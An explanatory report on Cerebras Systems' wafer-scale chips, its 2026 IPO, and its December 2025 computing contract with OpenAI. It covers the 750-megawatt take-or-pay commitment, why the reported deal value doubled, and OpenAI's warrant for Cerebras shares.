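# OpenAI's compute commitment to Cerebras and its equity stake in the company

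## Cerebras, OpenAI and the April 2026 filing

Cerebras Systems is a chip company in Sunnyvale, California. It makes the largest processor on the market, a single piece of silicon about the size of a dinner plate, and sells both machines built around it and computing that runs on them. In December 2025 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, signed a contract with Cerebras for 750 megawatts of computing capacity, worth more than $20 billion. It is by far the largest contract in Cerebras's history. OpenAI is also a lender to Cerebras and has a claim on its shares. The details became public on 17 April 2026, when Cerebras filed papers with the US securities regulator to sell its shares on the stock market.

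Cerebras was small for a contract of that size. In the final version of its prospectus, dated 13 May 2026, Cerebras (2026) reported revenue of $24.6 million for 2022 and $510.0 million for 2025, its best year until then. The OpenAI contract is worth roughly forty times the 2025 figure. Cerebras lost $145.9 million from operations in 2025, but a $363.3 million gain on a contract liability gave it a net profit of $237.8 million. Hardware sales made up about 70% of revenue that year. In the third quarter of 2026, hardware brought in $68.9 million and cloud and other services brought in $141.9 million, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026).

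### The wafer-scale chip

Chipmakers normally print many copies of a processor on a wafer, a thin slice of silicon, and then cut it into separate chips. Cerebras leaves the copies joined. Xie, Nanos and Kan (2026) explain in *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please*, a technical study for the research firm SemiAnalysis, that the factory prints the same pattern 84 times in a twelve-by-seven grid, and that Cerebras runs wiring across the strips where a saw would otherwise cut. The current design, the Wafer-Scale Engine 3 (WSE-3), measures 46,225 square millimetres, 58 times the area of the B200 chip from Nvidia, the leading maker of graphics processing units (GPUs), which run most AI models.

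A chip this large will always have flaws, which is one reason nobody had sold one before. Cerebras therefore builds in spares. Each wafer has 970,000 small processing cores, 900,000 of them active, and the wiring routes around the faulty ones. Xie and colleagues estimate that nearly every wafer is usable.

The WSE-3's memory is the important part for OpenAI. The chip has 44 gigabytes of SRAM, which stores data in transistors on the chip itself. SRAM is very fast, but it costs more and takes up more room than other memory, so ordinary chips have little of it. GPUs keep most of their data in separate stacks of memory chips beside the processor. Cerebras puts the WSE-3's memory bandwidth, the rate at which data can move between memory and cores, at 21 petabytes a second. That is 2,625 times the bandwidth of a B200 package, which holds two chips and by that ratio moves about 8 terabytes a second.

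Bandwidth matters in inference, the running of a trained model to produce answers, because a language model produces an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. For each token, the processor has to read the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, from memory. When serving a single user, it does only about two operations with each weight, a multiplication and an addition, before it needs the next one. If the weights fill 44 gigabytes and every token requires all of them, one B200 package takes about 5.5 milliseconds to read them, so on its own it cannot give that user more than about 180 tokens a second. At 21 petabytes a second, reading them takes two millionths of a second, and something other than memory limits the speed.

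Xie and colleagues express the same point as a ratio. The WSE-3 can perform 0.74 operations for each byte that its memory supplies, while the figure for GPUs is climbing past 1,000. A GPU therefore needs a lot of arithmetic per byte to stay busy. Operators provide it by serving many users together, so that the GPU reads the weights once for all of them, though each user's answer arrives more slowly. As a result, GPUs produce cheap tokens but are slower than wafers.

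How much faster is harder to pin down. Cerebras advertises answers "up to 15 times faster" than leading GPU systems on open-source models, which is a best case chosen by the seller. The demand for speed looks real enough. Xie and colleagues report that in April 2026 some 80% of their own firm's spending on AI went to a fast version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which cost six times the standard price for 2.5 times the speed. (It was not running on Cerebras chips as far as they report; the example bears only on what buyers will pay.)

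Cerebras gets this speed by giving up memory capacity. A wafer has 44 gigabytes of memory, which is a lot for SRAM but far less than the 288 gigabytes in a current GPU package. Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion weights, takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so Cerebras spreads it over four wafers. Each wafer holds some of the model's layers and passes its intermediate results to the next. Cerebras has little choice about dividing models this way, because the connection out of a wafer is fast enough for the intermediate results but not for the weights. It carries only 150 gigabytes a second, a sixth of what a single Nvidia Blackwell GPU can exchange with its neighbours.

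The same 44 gigabytes must also hold the model's working record of every conversation in progress, which grows with the length of the conversation and the number of users. DeepSeek V4, a Chinese open model, has 1.6 trillion weights. Compressed to half a byte each, they fill 800 gigabytes, so the weights alone need at least nineteen wafers. In May 2026 the largest model in regular service on Cerebras's public cloud had 120 billion weights. Xie and colleagues think the design makes it hard to serve large models economically, although they acknowledge that newer ways of compressing the conversation record could change this.

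In August 2026 Cerebras (2026) announced the CS-4, a rack with three wafers, faster links between wafers and, according to the company, support for models of more than 50 trillion weights in very large clusters. Each wafer still has 44 gigabytes of memory, so a bigger model still needs more wafers and more electricity. In a second SemiAnalysis article, *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, Xie, Shan and Chu (2026) attribute the CS-4's doubled speed mostly to higher power and clock frequency on the same generation of wafer.

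### Why computing deals come in megawatts

A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. These units measure the rate at which equipment draws electricity. They are useful for describing computing capacity because a data centre's fixed power supply limits how many machines it can run, whoever made them. Cerebras also calls power the largest operating expense in AI computing. A chip count would be less useful to a buyer, since one Cerebras wafer does the work of many GPUs and the supplier may introduce new models before a multi-year contract ends.

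Xie and colleagues give the power draw of one WSE-3 as 25 kilowatts, so 750 megawatts could run at most 30,000 chips of this generation. The actual number would be lower because other equipment needs power too. Cooling may use a good deal of it. Cerebras chills water to 5°C at its Oklahoma site, while Nvidia's comparable racks can use water at up to 45°C and often don't need chillers.

The amount of AI work a megawatt supports depends on the hardware. The CS-4 supplies each wafer with twice as much power as the previous machine did, so a megawatt runs only about twenty of the new wafers, but Cerebras claims up to ten times more output per watt. The company did not break that figure down in its announcement. Since a wafer uses double the power to give each user double the speed, the gain would have to come from serving many more users at once, and it may be much smaller in everyday use. Even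 so, a megawatt delivered in 2028 could provide several times as much computing as one delivered in 2026, so comparing two deals by price per megawatt is fair only if the hardware is similar.

### What a registration statement discloses

Before a company can sell shares to the American public, it must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which Cerebras did on Form S-1. The main part is the prospectus, which gives prospective investors information that a private company can usually keep to itself: its accounts, business risks, plans for the money, executive pay, main shareholders' holdings and dealings with related parties. Cerebras qualified as an "emerging growth company", a status for smaller issuers, so it could supply only two years of audited accounts and disclose less about executive pay.

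In the filing's discussion of risks, Cerebras had to address its reliance on a few customers, and it also described OpenAI's loan there. It had to list the shares it might later have to issue, including those for OpenAI, when it set out how many shares would exist after the sale. An announcement of a commercial deal doesn't have to include any of this, so the filing is a better source on the relationship than either company's earlier press releases.

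The April filing is still the company's own account. The SEC does not vouch for a prospectus, and Cerebras printed the standard warning on the cover that claiming otherwise is a criminal offence. A company cannot sell shares until its registration statement becomes "effective", and until then it can amend the document, as Cerebras did more than once. The final prospectus of 13 May takes precedence wherever it differs from the April filing.

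### From the first filing to the stock market

The April 2026 filing was Cerebras's second attempt to go public. Cerebras (2024) had announced a first registration statement on 30 September 2024, without giving a price or number of shares. That attempt ran into difficulty because of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi that then provided most of Cerebras's revenue and had agreed to buy $335 million of its shares. Both companies notified the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign stakes in American businesses for national security risks. Reuters reported that G42 had drawn closer scrutiny because of concern that companies in the Middle East could give China access to advanced American AI technology.

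Cerebras and G42 tried to avoid the committee's review by changing the deal to non-voting shares, over which they believed it had no jurisdiction, and withdrawing their notice, according to NBC Miami's *AI chipmaker Cerebras announces CFIUS clearance, a key step toward IPO*. At the end of March 2025, Cerebras said that the committee had cleared the sale. Srivastava (2025) later noted in *AI chip firm Cerebras Systems files to withdraw US IPO* that the review had by then delayed the offering for months.

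Despite the clearance, Cerebras withdrew the registration statement on 3 October 2025, days after raising $1.1 billion from private investors at a valuation of $8.1 billion. The timing was odd because Andrew Feldman, the chief executive, had just said that the new money would not affect the plan to go public (Bloomberg Law, *AI Computing, Chip Startup Cerebras Withdraws IPO Registration*, 2025). In its request to the SEC, Cerebras wrote only that it did not intend to make the offering "at this time" (SiliconANGLE, *Wafer-scale chip startup Cerebras withdraws IPO filing after $1.1B round*, 2025). The company also explained that the old documents "no longer reflected the current state of our business" (SiliconANGLE, *AI chip developer Cerebras Systems files to go public*, 2026). That explanation has some merit, since Cerebras had launched its inference cloud only in 2024 and the first filing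 described a business that depended heavily on one buyer in the Gulf.

Cerebras and OpenAI signed their contract within three months, in December 2025, and announced it in January 2026. Cerebras confidentially filed a new registration statement early in 2026, and in March it signed a term sheet with Amazon Web Services, which plans to put Cerebras machines in its data centres. On 17 April Cerebras (2026) announced the public filing, again without a price. Renaissance Capital's *AI chipmaker Cerebras Systems files for an estimated $2 billion IPO* (2026), published that day, estimated the likely proceeds at up to $2.0 billion.

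On 4 May Cerebras offered 28 million shares at $115 to $125 each, which would have raised up to $3.5 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Rival Cerebras Seeks to Raise $3.5 Billion in US IPO* (2026). A week later, Cerebras increased the offer to 30 million shares at $150 to $160 in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). On 13 May it priced the shares at $185, above the raised range, and the sale brought in $5.55 billion before fees.

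Cerebras shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 14 May, opening at $350 and closing at $311.07, up 68% on the offer price. Bloomberg Law's *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year’s Biggest IPO* (2026) gave the company's market value as $67 billion, while GamesBeat's *AI chip maker Cerebras Systems hits $95B valuation after IPO* put it at about $95 billion for the same closing price. The difference probably comes from which shares were counted. The prospectus listed 215.1 million shares outstanding, worth $67 billion at the closing price. It also listed about 93 million shares excluded from that total, mostly employee stock options and awards and the shares under OpenAI's warrant. Including them brings the value to just under $96 billion.

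Even the lower figure is eight times the valuation at which private investors had bought in the previous autumn. The increase cannot be credited to OpenAI alone, since Cerebras had also raised new money and signed Amazon, and Bloomberg Law took the first day's trading as a sign of investors' appetite for AI chips and data centres in general. But anyone buying the shares was also relying on OpenAI, whose contract, Cerebras told investors, represented "a substantial portion of our projected revenues over the next several years".

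The filing disclosed three arrangements between OpenAI and Cerebras. Under a purchase contract, the master relationship agreement, OpenAI buys computing from Cerebras. A warrant gives OpenAI the right to buy Cerebras shares from the company at a fixed price if OpenAI meets certain conditions. The third arrangement is a loan from OpenAI to Cerebras, which the prospectus calls the working capital loan.

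## What OpenAI committed to buy and why the figure doubled

The master relationship agreement took effect on 24 December 2025. Andrew Feldman signed it for Cerebras, and Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, signed for OpenAI. Cerebras' *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 4 May, includes a copy because companies that sell shares to the American public must publicly file their important contracts with the SEC.

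In the copy, Cerebras blacked out all eight attachments, including the delivery schedule, the fees and the service standards, along with many numbers and some whole clauses in the main text. SEC rules allow companies to redact confidential terms that are "not material", though the price seems material in a contract worth more than $20 billion. Cerebras's prospectus describes a few of the missing terms in general language.

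OpenAI is buying a service from Cerebras, which hosts OpenAI's models on its own machines. OpenAI uses the hosted models to answer its customers. The two companies choose the data centres together, and Cerebras, OpenAI or an outside operator may run them. A joint committee oversees the choice of sites, the timing of deliveries and the fees.

### The 750 megawatts that OpenAI must buy

Cerebras has to make 750 megawatts available in three equal batches, and OpenAI has to buy all of it. OpenAI also has an option to buy another 1.25 gigawatts.

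| Deadline | Capacity added | Running total | OpenAI's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of 2026 | 250 MW | 250 MW | Must buy |
| End of 2027 | 250 MW | 500 MW | Must buy |
| End of 2028 | 250 MW | 750 MW | Must buy |
| During 2029 and 2030 | 1,250 MW | 2,000 MW | May buy |

The contract divides each batch into capacity segments. Each segment has its own delivery date, and OpenAI's term for it starts when Cerebras delivers it, normally at the beginning of a month. Segments in the first part of the commitment run for three years and later ones for four, but Cerebras redacted the point where the term changes. OpenAI can renew a three-year segment twice and a four-year segment once, for a year each time, so no segment lasts longer than five years. Cerebras can apparently refuse some renewals, under a condition it also redacted.

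Because the terms are staggered, OpenAI may not have the full 750 megawatts for long. If Cerebras delivers each batch close to its deadline, the last machines will start running at the end of 2028. The first three-year terms will end about a year later, and the total will then fall unless OpenAI renews. A four-year segment delivered at the end of 2028 would run until the end of 2032.

The contract measures capacity by the electricity used by the "systems" behind the service. It defines these as Cerebras's CS-3 machines (the model on sale when the companies signed) and any other equipment or infrastructure that Cerebras uses to provide the service. Read literally, this includes networking gear and perhaps cooling, whose power use would then count towards the 750 megawatts. The definition also covers newer machines such as the CS-4.

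A quota in megawatts measures the power supplied to the machines, so on its own it would let Cerebras deliver slow, inefficient equipment. The service agreement and an attachment on the finished system's "objectives" presumably protect OpenAI against this, but Cerebras redacted both. OpenAI also limited how thinly Cerebras can spread the machines. Each batch has a maximum number of data centres, and Cerebras's prospectus mentions minimum capacity thresholds, but the figures are secret. These limits probably make the machines easier to run, since OpenAI's larger models need many wafers working together. They also prevent Cerebras from meeting a deadline by using small sites that happen to be free.

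The companies agreed to negotiate by 15 February 2026 the terms on which OpenAI could buy some machines outright, either on top of the service or in place of some of it. Any machines OpenAI bought would count towards the 750 megawatts. The list of contracts in the 11 May amendment includes no such purchase agreement, so the talks may have ended without a deal, or the companies may have let the date pass.

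### The 1.25 gigawatts that OpenAI may buy

OpenAI can order the additional capacity in two parts, for delivery in 2029 and 2030, if it gives written notice far enough ahead. Cerebras redacted the size of each part and the notice period, but it disclosed their total size, 1.25 gigawatts, in its prospectus. If OpenAI orders, Cerebras must deliver at prices and service levels at least as good for OpenAI as those for the first 750 megawatts.

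This right is valuable because OpenAI can still buy at the old price if fast inference is scarce in 2029, or negotiate a new deal with Cerebras or another supplier if computing has become much cheaper. Cerebras, meanwhile, may have to line up electricity and buildings for an order that never arrives. OpenAI does have one incentive to buy the whole 2 gigawatts, since its warrant for Cerebras shares vests in full only if it does.

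The 2-gigawatt figure for the deal combines a firm order with an option to buy more capacity. OpenAI owes nothing for the additional capacity until it exercises the option.

### Take-or-pay and the costs passed through to OpenAI

Cerebras calls OpenAI's purchases "take-or-pay capacity commitments", meaning that OpenAI must pay for the capacity it has reserved even if it doesn't use it. The contract supports this description. OpenAI cannot cancel its payment obligations, get its fees refunded, or deduct money it thinks Cerebras owes it from its payments. The contract contains an exception to these rules, which Cerebras redacted.

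OpenAI would have trouble getting rid of capacity it did not need, because it can use the service only for its own business and that of its affiliates. That includes serving customers, but it seems to rule out renting idle machines to another AI developer.

The take-or-pay terms give Cerebras only limited protection. OpenAI starts paying for capacity only as Cerebras delivers it, so Cerebras carries the risk of delay. The protection also depends on OpenAI being able to pay. If OpenAI stopped paying, Cerebras could declare a breach and end the contract, but it would then need new customers for its machines while still paying rent on its data centres. Cerebras warns that its leases generally run longer than its contracts with inference customers and are hard to leave.

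OpenAI's fees have three parts. System fees cover the use of the machines, professional services fees cover extra engineering work that OpenAI requests, and pass-through expenses reimburse Cerebras for money it spends on OpenAI's behalf. The prospectus describes the pass-through expenses only as "certain data center–related costs", and Cerebras blacked out the definition in the contract. They probably include electricity and rent.

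Passing costs through shifts the risk of price increases from Cerebras to OpenAI. If electricity is a pass-through expense and its price at a data centre doubles in 2028, OpenAI pays the increase, which under a fixed fee would have come out of Cerebras's profit. Because this gives Cerebras less reason to economise, the contract requires it to keep records of these expenses and lets OpenAI send in an outside auditor. Cerebras must refund any overcharge the auditor finds. The companies also agreed to look for savings together, and Cerebras must pursue tax breaks for the sites.

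### What happens if Cerebras delivers late or the service fails

Cerebras warns in its prospectus that OpenAI can end part or all of the agreement if capacity arrives late or if the service falls short by "a certain level". Several milder remedies for lateness apply before OpenAI can do so.

When a segment is late, its term shrinks by the length of the delay. In effect the end date stays where it was, and Cerebras loses the revenue for good. If a whole 250-megawatt batch with a three-year term came six months late, OpenAI would pay for two and a half years of it, a sixth less than planned. With $20 billion divided equally among the three batches, the loss would be about $1.1 billion. (The penalty applies only after a date that Cerebras blacked out, so the earliest segments may have had some leeway.)

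If the delay continues, Cerebras owes OpenAI something further, probably compensation, but that part of the clause is blank. After a still longer delay, either company can cancel the undelivered part of the segment, which gives Cerebras a way out if it cannot get a site working.

Neither company is liable for failures caused by events beyond its reasonable control, except that OpenAI must still make its payments. Cerebras redacted the examples of such events, so it is unclear whether they include a utility connecting a site late or a chip factory falling behind, the delays a data centre builder would expect to face.

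The consequences of poor service are harder to assess because the service agreement is one of the missing attachments. Cerebras told investors that missed service levels could lead to credits, refunds or damages under the OpenAI contract and most of its other customer agreements. The prospectus also mentions OpenAI's right to terminate over repeated or serious failures. That right does not appear separately in the readable part of the contract and is probably in one of the passages Cerebras removed.

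Either company can end the whole agreement if the other commits a serious breach and fails to correct it, goes out of business, or enters bankruptcy proceedings that it cannot get dismissed. Either can also end it if a competitor named in the contract buys the other during a set period. If the agreement ends for any reason except OpenAI's breach, Cerebras must, if OpenAI asks, keep the service running for a transition period, and OpenAI can demand repayment of its loan.

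Outsiders might not hear about a dispute between OpenAI and Cerebras until late in the process. Disputes go first to the joint committee, then to more senior people, and then to private arbitration in New York. The companies have agreed to keep even the existence of an arbitration confidential unless the law requires them to disclose it.

### The price of a megawatt

Cerebras has not published its fees, but $20 billion for 750 megawatts averages about $26.7 million per megawatt over the whole term. That is $8.9 million per megawatt a year if every segment runs for three years and $6.7 million if every segment runs for four. The contract has both three-year and four-year segments. The average is $8.0 million a year if only the last 250 megawatts have four-year terms, and $7.3 million if the last 500 do.

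These figures are low estimates, because Cerebras values the deal at "more than" $20 billion. Its total backlog for all customers was $24.6 billion at the end of 2025, which sets an upper limit. If OpenAI accounted for all of it, the price would be $32.8 million per megawatt, or between $8.2 million and $10.9 million per megawatt per year.

A megawatt could power at most forty WSE-3 chips, so OpenAI is paying an average of at least $667,000 per chip over the term. That would include the machine around the chip, its operation and perhaps the building and electricity, so it is not the price of a Cerebras machine, and comparing it with the list price of a GPU would be misleading.

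With all 750 megawatts in service, OpenAI would pay Cerebras between $5.0 billion and $6.7 billion a year, roughly ten to thirteen times Cerebras's total 2025 revenue. At the same average price, the additional 1.25 gigawatts would cost another $33 billion, for a total of about $53 billion, of which OpenAI has committed to less than two-fifths.

### From $10 billion to $20 billion

OpenAI and Cerebras announced their deal on 14 January 2026 without giving a price. It covered 750 megawatts of computing capacity, which OpenAI said it would add "in phases". The first reported price came from Bloomberg's *OpenAI Signs $10 Billion Deal With Cerebras for AI Computing* (2026), which cited people familiar with the matter and put the value at more than $10 billion. In April Cerebras valued the deal at more than $20 billion, still for 750 megawatts.

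A renegotiation between January and April is an unlikely explanation for the higher figure. In their letter at the front of the prospectus, Cerebras's founders give the higher value for the deal announced in January and mention no later change to it.

The filed contracts also suggest that no amendment added $10 billion to Cerebras's largest contract. Such an amendment would be an important contract, so Cerebras would have had to file it, but the 11 May list of exhibits includes the agreement of 24 December 2025 and no amendment to it. BamSEC's *Cerebras Systems Inc*, an index of the company's filed contracts, shows two versions of the agreement, one of 23 pages from the April filing and one of 24 pages from a later amendment to the registration statement. The later version, filed on 4 May, has the same December dates and describes the same 750 megawatts. Cerebras may have refiled it because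 the SEC's staff objected to what the company had blacked out, as sometimes happens.

The best evidence is the backlog in Cerebras's accounts, which is revenue that customers have contracted for but the company has not yet earned (formally, "remaining performance obligations"). Backlog includes only firm orders, so OpenAI's option on 1.25 gigawatts would not count. Cerebras's backlog was $24.6 billion on 31 December 2025, according to Claw Times, a small news site relaying a CNBC report on the April filing. That date was a week after the contract took effect and two weeks before Bloomberg reported $10 billion.

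If OpenAI's contract had been worth only $10 billion on 31 December 2025, Cerebras would have needed $14.6 billion of firm orders from other customers to reach its reported backlog. That is about 29 times its 2025 revenue from all customers. It is much more likely that the OpenAI contract was already worth over $20 billion. Cerebras prepared its accounts after January (the auditor signed its report on 31 March), but a backlog figure for 31 December should count only the contracts in force that day, not later changes to them.

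The backlog also grew little afterwards. Cerebras (2026) reported $25.4 billion with its second-quarter results, $0.8 billion more than at the end of 2025. New orders were probably larger than $0.8 billion, because Cerebras had turned some of the old backlog into revenue in the meantime, but they cannot have included another $10 billion from OpenAI. Amazon's order could explain part of the increase, since the term sheet it signed in March includes a binding multi-year lease.

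The published figure doubled even though, as far as anyone can tell, the contract stayed the same. Bloomberg reported "more than $10 billion", which is also true of a $20 billion contract. Its sources may have been cautious, or they may have known only a rough minimum. Two people could also arrive at figures this far apart from the same contract.

The two figures could differ because only one includes pass-through expenses. The contract counts these as part of the fees, so a total for all fees would include them, while a figure for the machines alone might not. To explain the whole gap, pass-through expenses would have to be about $10 billion, or $3.3 million to $4.4 million a year for each megawatt. Electricity would account for only about $0.7 million of that, since a megawatt running all year uses 8.76 million kilowatt-hours, at about eight cents each. Rent, cooling and other building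 costs would have to make up the rest. They might cover part of it, but Cerebras has not published the amounts.

Longer terms explain the doubling less well. Extending a three-year segment to five years raises its cost by two-thirds, and extending a four-year segment to five raises it by a quarter, so extensions could bring a $10 billion commitment to at most $16.7 billion. The original figure was "more than $10 billion", and a commitment of $12 billion could reach $20 billion, but only if every renewal were treated as certain. Renewals are OpenAI's choice and should not be in a backlog of firm orders, and that backlog was already well above $20 billion.

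It's also possible that the January figure covered only part of the contract's life. The companies spoke of building the capacity "through 2028". Suppose that Cerebras delivered it at a steady pace from the start of 2026 to the end of 2028, and that each segment lasted three years. OpenAI would then have used half of the computing it was buying by the end of 2028, and would use the rest from 2029 to 2031. Spending through 2028 would come to about $10 billion of a $20 billion contract. This explanation fits the numbers, but it is a guess.

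In April 2026, the technology news site The Information reported instead that OpenAI had doubled its order and might spend $30 billion. If "doubled" refers to computing capacity, the report conflicts with the filing, which still lists a firm order of 750 megawatts. If it refers to dollars, it may only reflect the difference between the January press figure and the new one. The companies could also have discussed a larger order without signing it, but such talks would not explain a backlog that already existed in December.

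The $30 billion figure is easier to reconcile with the contract, and it doesn't require a new order. At the average price, $30 billion would buy 1,125 megawatts, which is the firm order plus 30% of the additional capacity. OpenAI could also spend about that much on the original 750 megawatts by renewing them. At the same yearly price, five years of the full 750 megawatts would cost $25 billion to $33 billion, depending on how many segments start with three-year terms. The extra spending would be optional in either case.

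What the companies have published does not establish why the figure doubled. The fee schedule would probably settle the question, but Cerebras removed it from the public copy. The evidence does indicate that OpenAI's firm commitment was already worth about $20 billion or more when the press reported half that amount. The April figure therefore probably does not mean that OpenAI's demand for Cerebras chips had doubled in three months.

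### When the backlog turns into revenue

According to Claw Times, Cerebras expected to recognise 15% of the $24.6 billion, or about $3.7 billion, as revenue in 2026 and 2027 combined. The other $20.9 billion falls in 2028 or later.

The contract's timetable makes this slow start unsurprising. If each batch went into service only on its deadline, OpenAI would have had 250 megawatts for one year by the end of 2027. That is 9% to 11% of the computing it has ordered, depending on the mix of three-year and four-year terms. If deliveries were spread evenly through each year, the share would be 18% to 22%. Cerebras's 15% lies between these two ranges, and its backlog includes other customers, some of whose orders it may fill sooner. Cerebras therefore seems to have planned to deliver much of OpenAI's capacity late in each year, close to the deadlines, which would leave little room for delay before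 OpenAI's remedies begin to apply.

Cerebras is counting on these orders to meet its revenue forecasts. In November 2026 it raised its forecast for the year's core revenue, which leaves out the deduction for shares given to customers, to between $940 million and $960 million, according to 24/7 Wall St. In August it had announced a plan to "more than triple revenue in 2027". Tripling the new forecast would give about $2.9 billion in 2027, for a two-year total of at least $3.8 billion. The $3.7 billion that Cerebras expected from its backlog would cover nearly all of that minimum.

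The $25.4 billion backlog reported for the middle of 2026 does not include business signed since then. In *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock*, Wheatley (2026) reported in November that the share price had risen 17% after the third-quarter results and a deal with Microsoft. New customers can add to the backlog, but they don't change the timing of OpenAI's part of it. Cerebras will earn most of that part only after 2027, for machines it has yet to install.

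## How the warrant gives OpenAI shares in Cerebras

Cerebras issued the warrant in December 2025, when the two companies signed the purchase contract. It lets OpenAI buy up to 33,445,026 new Cerebras shares for $0.00001 each, so all of them would cost about $334. The shares vest in stages, and OpenAI can buy each batch only after a particular event, such as a delivery date for computing capacity. The warrant expires soon after OpenAI's purchase commitments end, or in December 2035 if that comes first.

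### A warrant compared with a purchase, an option and a discount

OpenAI doesn't have to use, or "exercise", its warrant. If it does, Cerebras creates new shares and sells them to OpenAI at the fixed price.

An ordinary buyer of shares pays roughly what they are worth and can lose that money. Investors in Cerebras's public offering in May 2026 paid $185 a share. At that price, the shares covered by OpenAI's warrant would have cost $6.19 billion.

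Most options to buy shares have an exercise price close to the market price on the day the company grants them, so the holder profits only if the shares rise. If OpenAI had received a right to buy at $185, it would not have been worth exercising on 30 November 2026, when Cerebras closed at $99.56, according to EconoTimes' *Cerebras Systems Rises 5.65% Yet Closes Below Daily EMAs* (2026). Cerebras has authorised a smaller warrant that is more like an ordinary option, for 2,696,678 shares at $100 each. Its holder would have lost 44 cents a share by exercising it at that day's closing price. OpenAI's warrant would still have produced a share worth $99.56 for a thousandth of a cent. OpenAI's warrant loses value when the shares fall, but it keeps some value unless the shares become worthless.

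The exercise price equals the shares' par value, a nominal amount per share set in a company's charter. OpenAI therefore gets the shares effectively free once it has met the conditions.

That makes the warrant most like a discount for a large customer, though a discount would have affected Cerebras differently. If Cerebras had taken 10% off a $20 billion bill, it would have collected $18 billion, and OpenAI would have saved $2 billion whatever happened to the share price. With the warrant, Cerebras collects the full fees, which suits a company that has to install machines before it can charge for them. Its other shareholders bear the cost, because they end up owning a smaller part of the company. The size of the concession also depends on the share price, which neither side could have known when they signed. (In its accounts Cerebras subtracts the value of the shares from revenue, much as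 it would a discount.)

OpenAI had made a similar arrangement two months earlier with AMD, another chipmaker. In *Exhibit 4.1*, AMD described its warrant as "an incentive for OpenAI to make substantial purchases".

### How the shares vest

In the final prospectus, Cerebras divides the warrant into three parts.

| What has to happen | Shares | Part of the warrant | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cerebras receives OpenAI's loan | 4,459,337 | 13.3% | Vested in January 2026 |
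| Cerebras's market value exceeds $40 billion, or OpenAI makes certain payments under the contract | 5,574,171 | 16.7% | Vested in June 2026 |
| Agreed delivery dates for computing capacity arrive | 23,411,518 | 70.0% | Vests in stages, and in full only if OpenAI buys 2 gigawatts |

OpenAI earned 4.5 million shares by lending Cerebras about $1 billion, almost a year before the first 250 megawatts of capacity were due. At the offer price of $185, those shares were worth $825 million, and Cerebras still had to repay the loan.

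The 5.6 million shares in the table's middle row vested once either Cerebras's market value or OpenAI's payments reached a set level. OpenAI would have received the shares anyway after paying enough of its bills, so the rise in Cerebras's market value could only make them vest sooner.

Cerebras calculates its market value for this test by multiplying its total shares, of all classes, by the average share price over 30 days, weighted by trading volume. A value of $40 billion must have seemed distant when the companies signed, because private investors had valued Cerebras at $8.1 billion that autumn. By May, Cerebras was close to that value. It had about 223 million shares after the offering, including the 4.5 million extra shares that the banks bought and 3.7 million non-voting shares issued since December, so the average price had to exceed about $179 to meet the test. That is less than the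 $185 that investors had just paid.

In its quarterly report of 12 August 2026, Cerebras disclosed that these shares had vested in June, almost certainly because of the company's market value. Trading began on 14 May, so the first 30-day average was complete on 12 June if the contract counts calendar days, or on 26 June if it counts trading days. The share price was well above $179 for much of that time, closing at $311.07 on the first day. BamSEC lists it at $201.01 on 5 June, with a market value of $43.3 billion. OpenAI's payments are a less likely trigger because it pays for capacity only as Cerebras delivers it, and little of the first 250 megawatts can have been running by then. Even in the third quarter, Cerebras earned only $141.9 million in revenue from cloud and other services across all customers. However, Cerebras does not state the required payments in the prospectus, so the threshold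 could be low.

The condition refers to the "first date" on which the market value exceeds $40 billion, so the later fall in the share price made no difference. At the closing price on 30 November, Cerebras was worth about $24 billion.

### The shares tied to deliveries

The remaining 23.4 million shares depend on how much computing OpenAI buys. They vest in several batches on "certain committed delivery dates", including dates the companies have yet to agree on for the additional 1.25 gigawatts. Cerebras's description of the vesting gives only a total for the full 2 gigawatts, not the number of shares tied to the 750 megawatts that OpenAI must buy.

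If the shares vest in proportion to capacity, which is the simplest assumption, each 250 megawatts would bring OpenAI about 2.9 million shares, and the three batches due by the end of 2028 would bring 8.8 million. The other 14.6 million would depend on the additional capacity. OpenAI would finish the firm commitment with 18.8 million shares in all, or 56% of the warrant.

The real split could be quite different. Cerebras would have attached most of the shares to the additional capacity if it mainly wanted to encourage OpenAI to order it. If OpenAI had more bargaining power, it would have wanted more of the shares early. After 750 megawatts, OpenAI could have between a little over 10 million and a little under 33.4 million shares, and the proportional figure is only a reasonable guess within that range.

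The phrase "committed delivery dates" is also ambiguous about delays. A batch of shares could vest on the contract date even if the machines are late, or only once Cerebras has delivered them. The difference matters to other shareholders, because under the second reading they would not be diluted for capacity that isn't yet earning anything. It matters much less to OpenAI than the purchase contract's remedies for late delivery.

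### OpenAI's purchase in July 2026

OpenAI first exercised the warrant in July 2026. According to Cerebras's August report, OpenAI bought 10,033,508 shares for about $100. This equals the number of shares that vested with the loan plus those that vested in June, so OpenAI bought every share available to it. The purchase gave it 4.2% of Cerebras, which implies about 238 million shares outstanding at the time.

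OpenAI could have bought the 4.5 million loan shares at any time from January. It lost little by waiting, because the exercise price was fixed and Cerebras has never paid a dividend and doesn't expect to in the foreseeable future. But because it waited, OpenAI had only the right to buy shares, and owned none, when Cerebras filed its registration statement in April and when trading began in May.

Since July, the warrant has covered only the 23.4 million shares tied to delivery dates. The first of these dates should fall by the end of 2026, the deadline for Cerebras to make 250 megawatts available. OpenAI can no longer gain shares through another loan or a rise in the share price.

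### What the stake is worth

If every share vests, OpenAI will have received 33.4 million shares, which would be 12.8% of a total of about 261 million. That total is the 238 million shares outstanding in August plus the 23.4 million OpenAI has yet to buy. The actual percentage will probably be lower, because Cerebras will also issue shares to employees and perhaps to new investors before the last delivery in 2030.

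The table below gives the value of OpenAI's shares at the offer price and at the closing price on 30 November. The middle row assumes that shares vest in proportion to capacity.

| Stage | Shares | Part of Cerebras | Value at $185 | Value at $99.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bought in July 2026 | 10.0 million | 4.2% | $1.86 billion | $1.00 billion |
| After 750 megawatts | 18.8 million | 7.6% | $3.48 billion | $1.87 billion |
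| After 2 gigawatts | 33.4 million | 12.8% | $6.19 billion | $3.33 billion |

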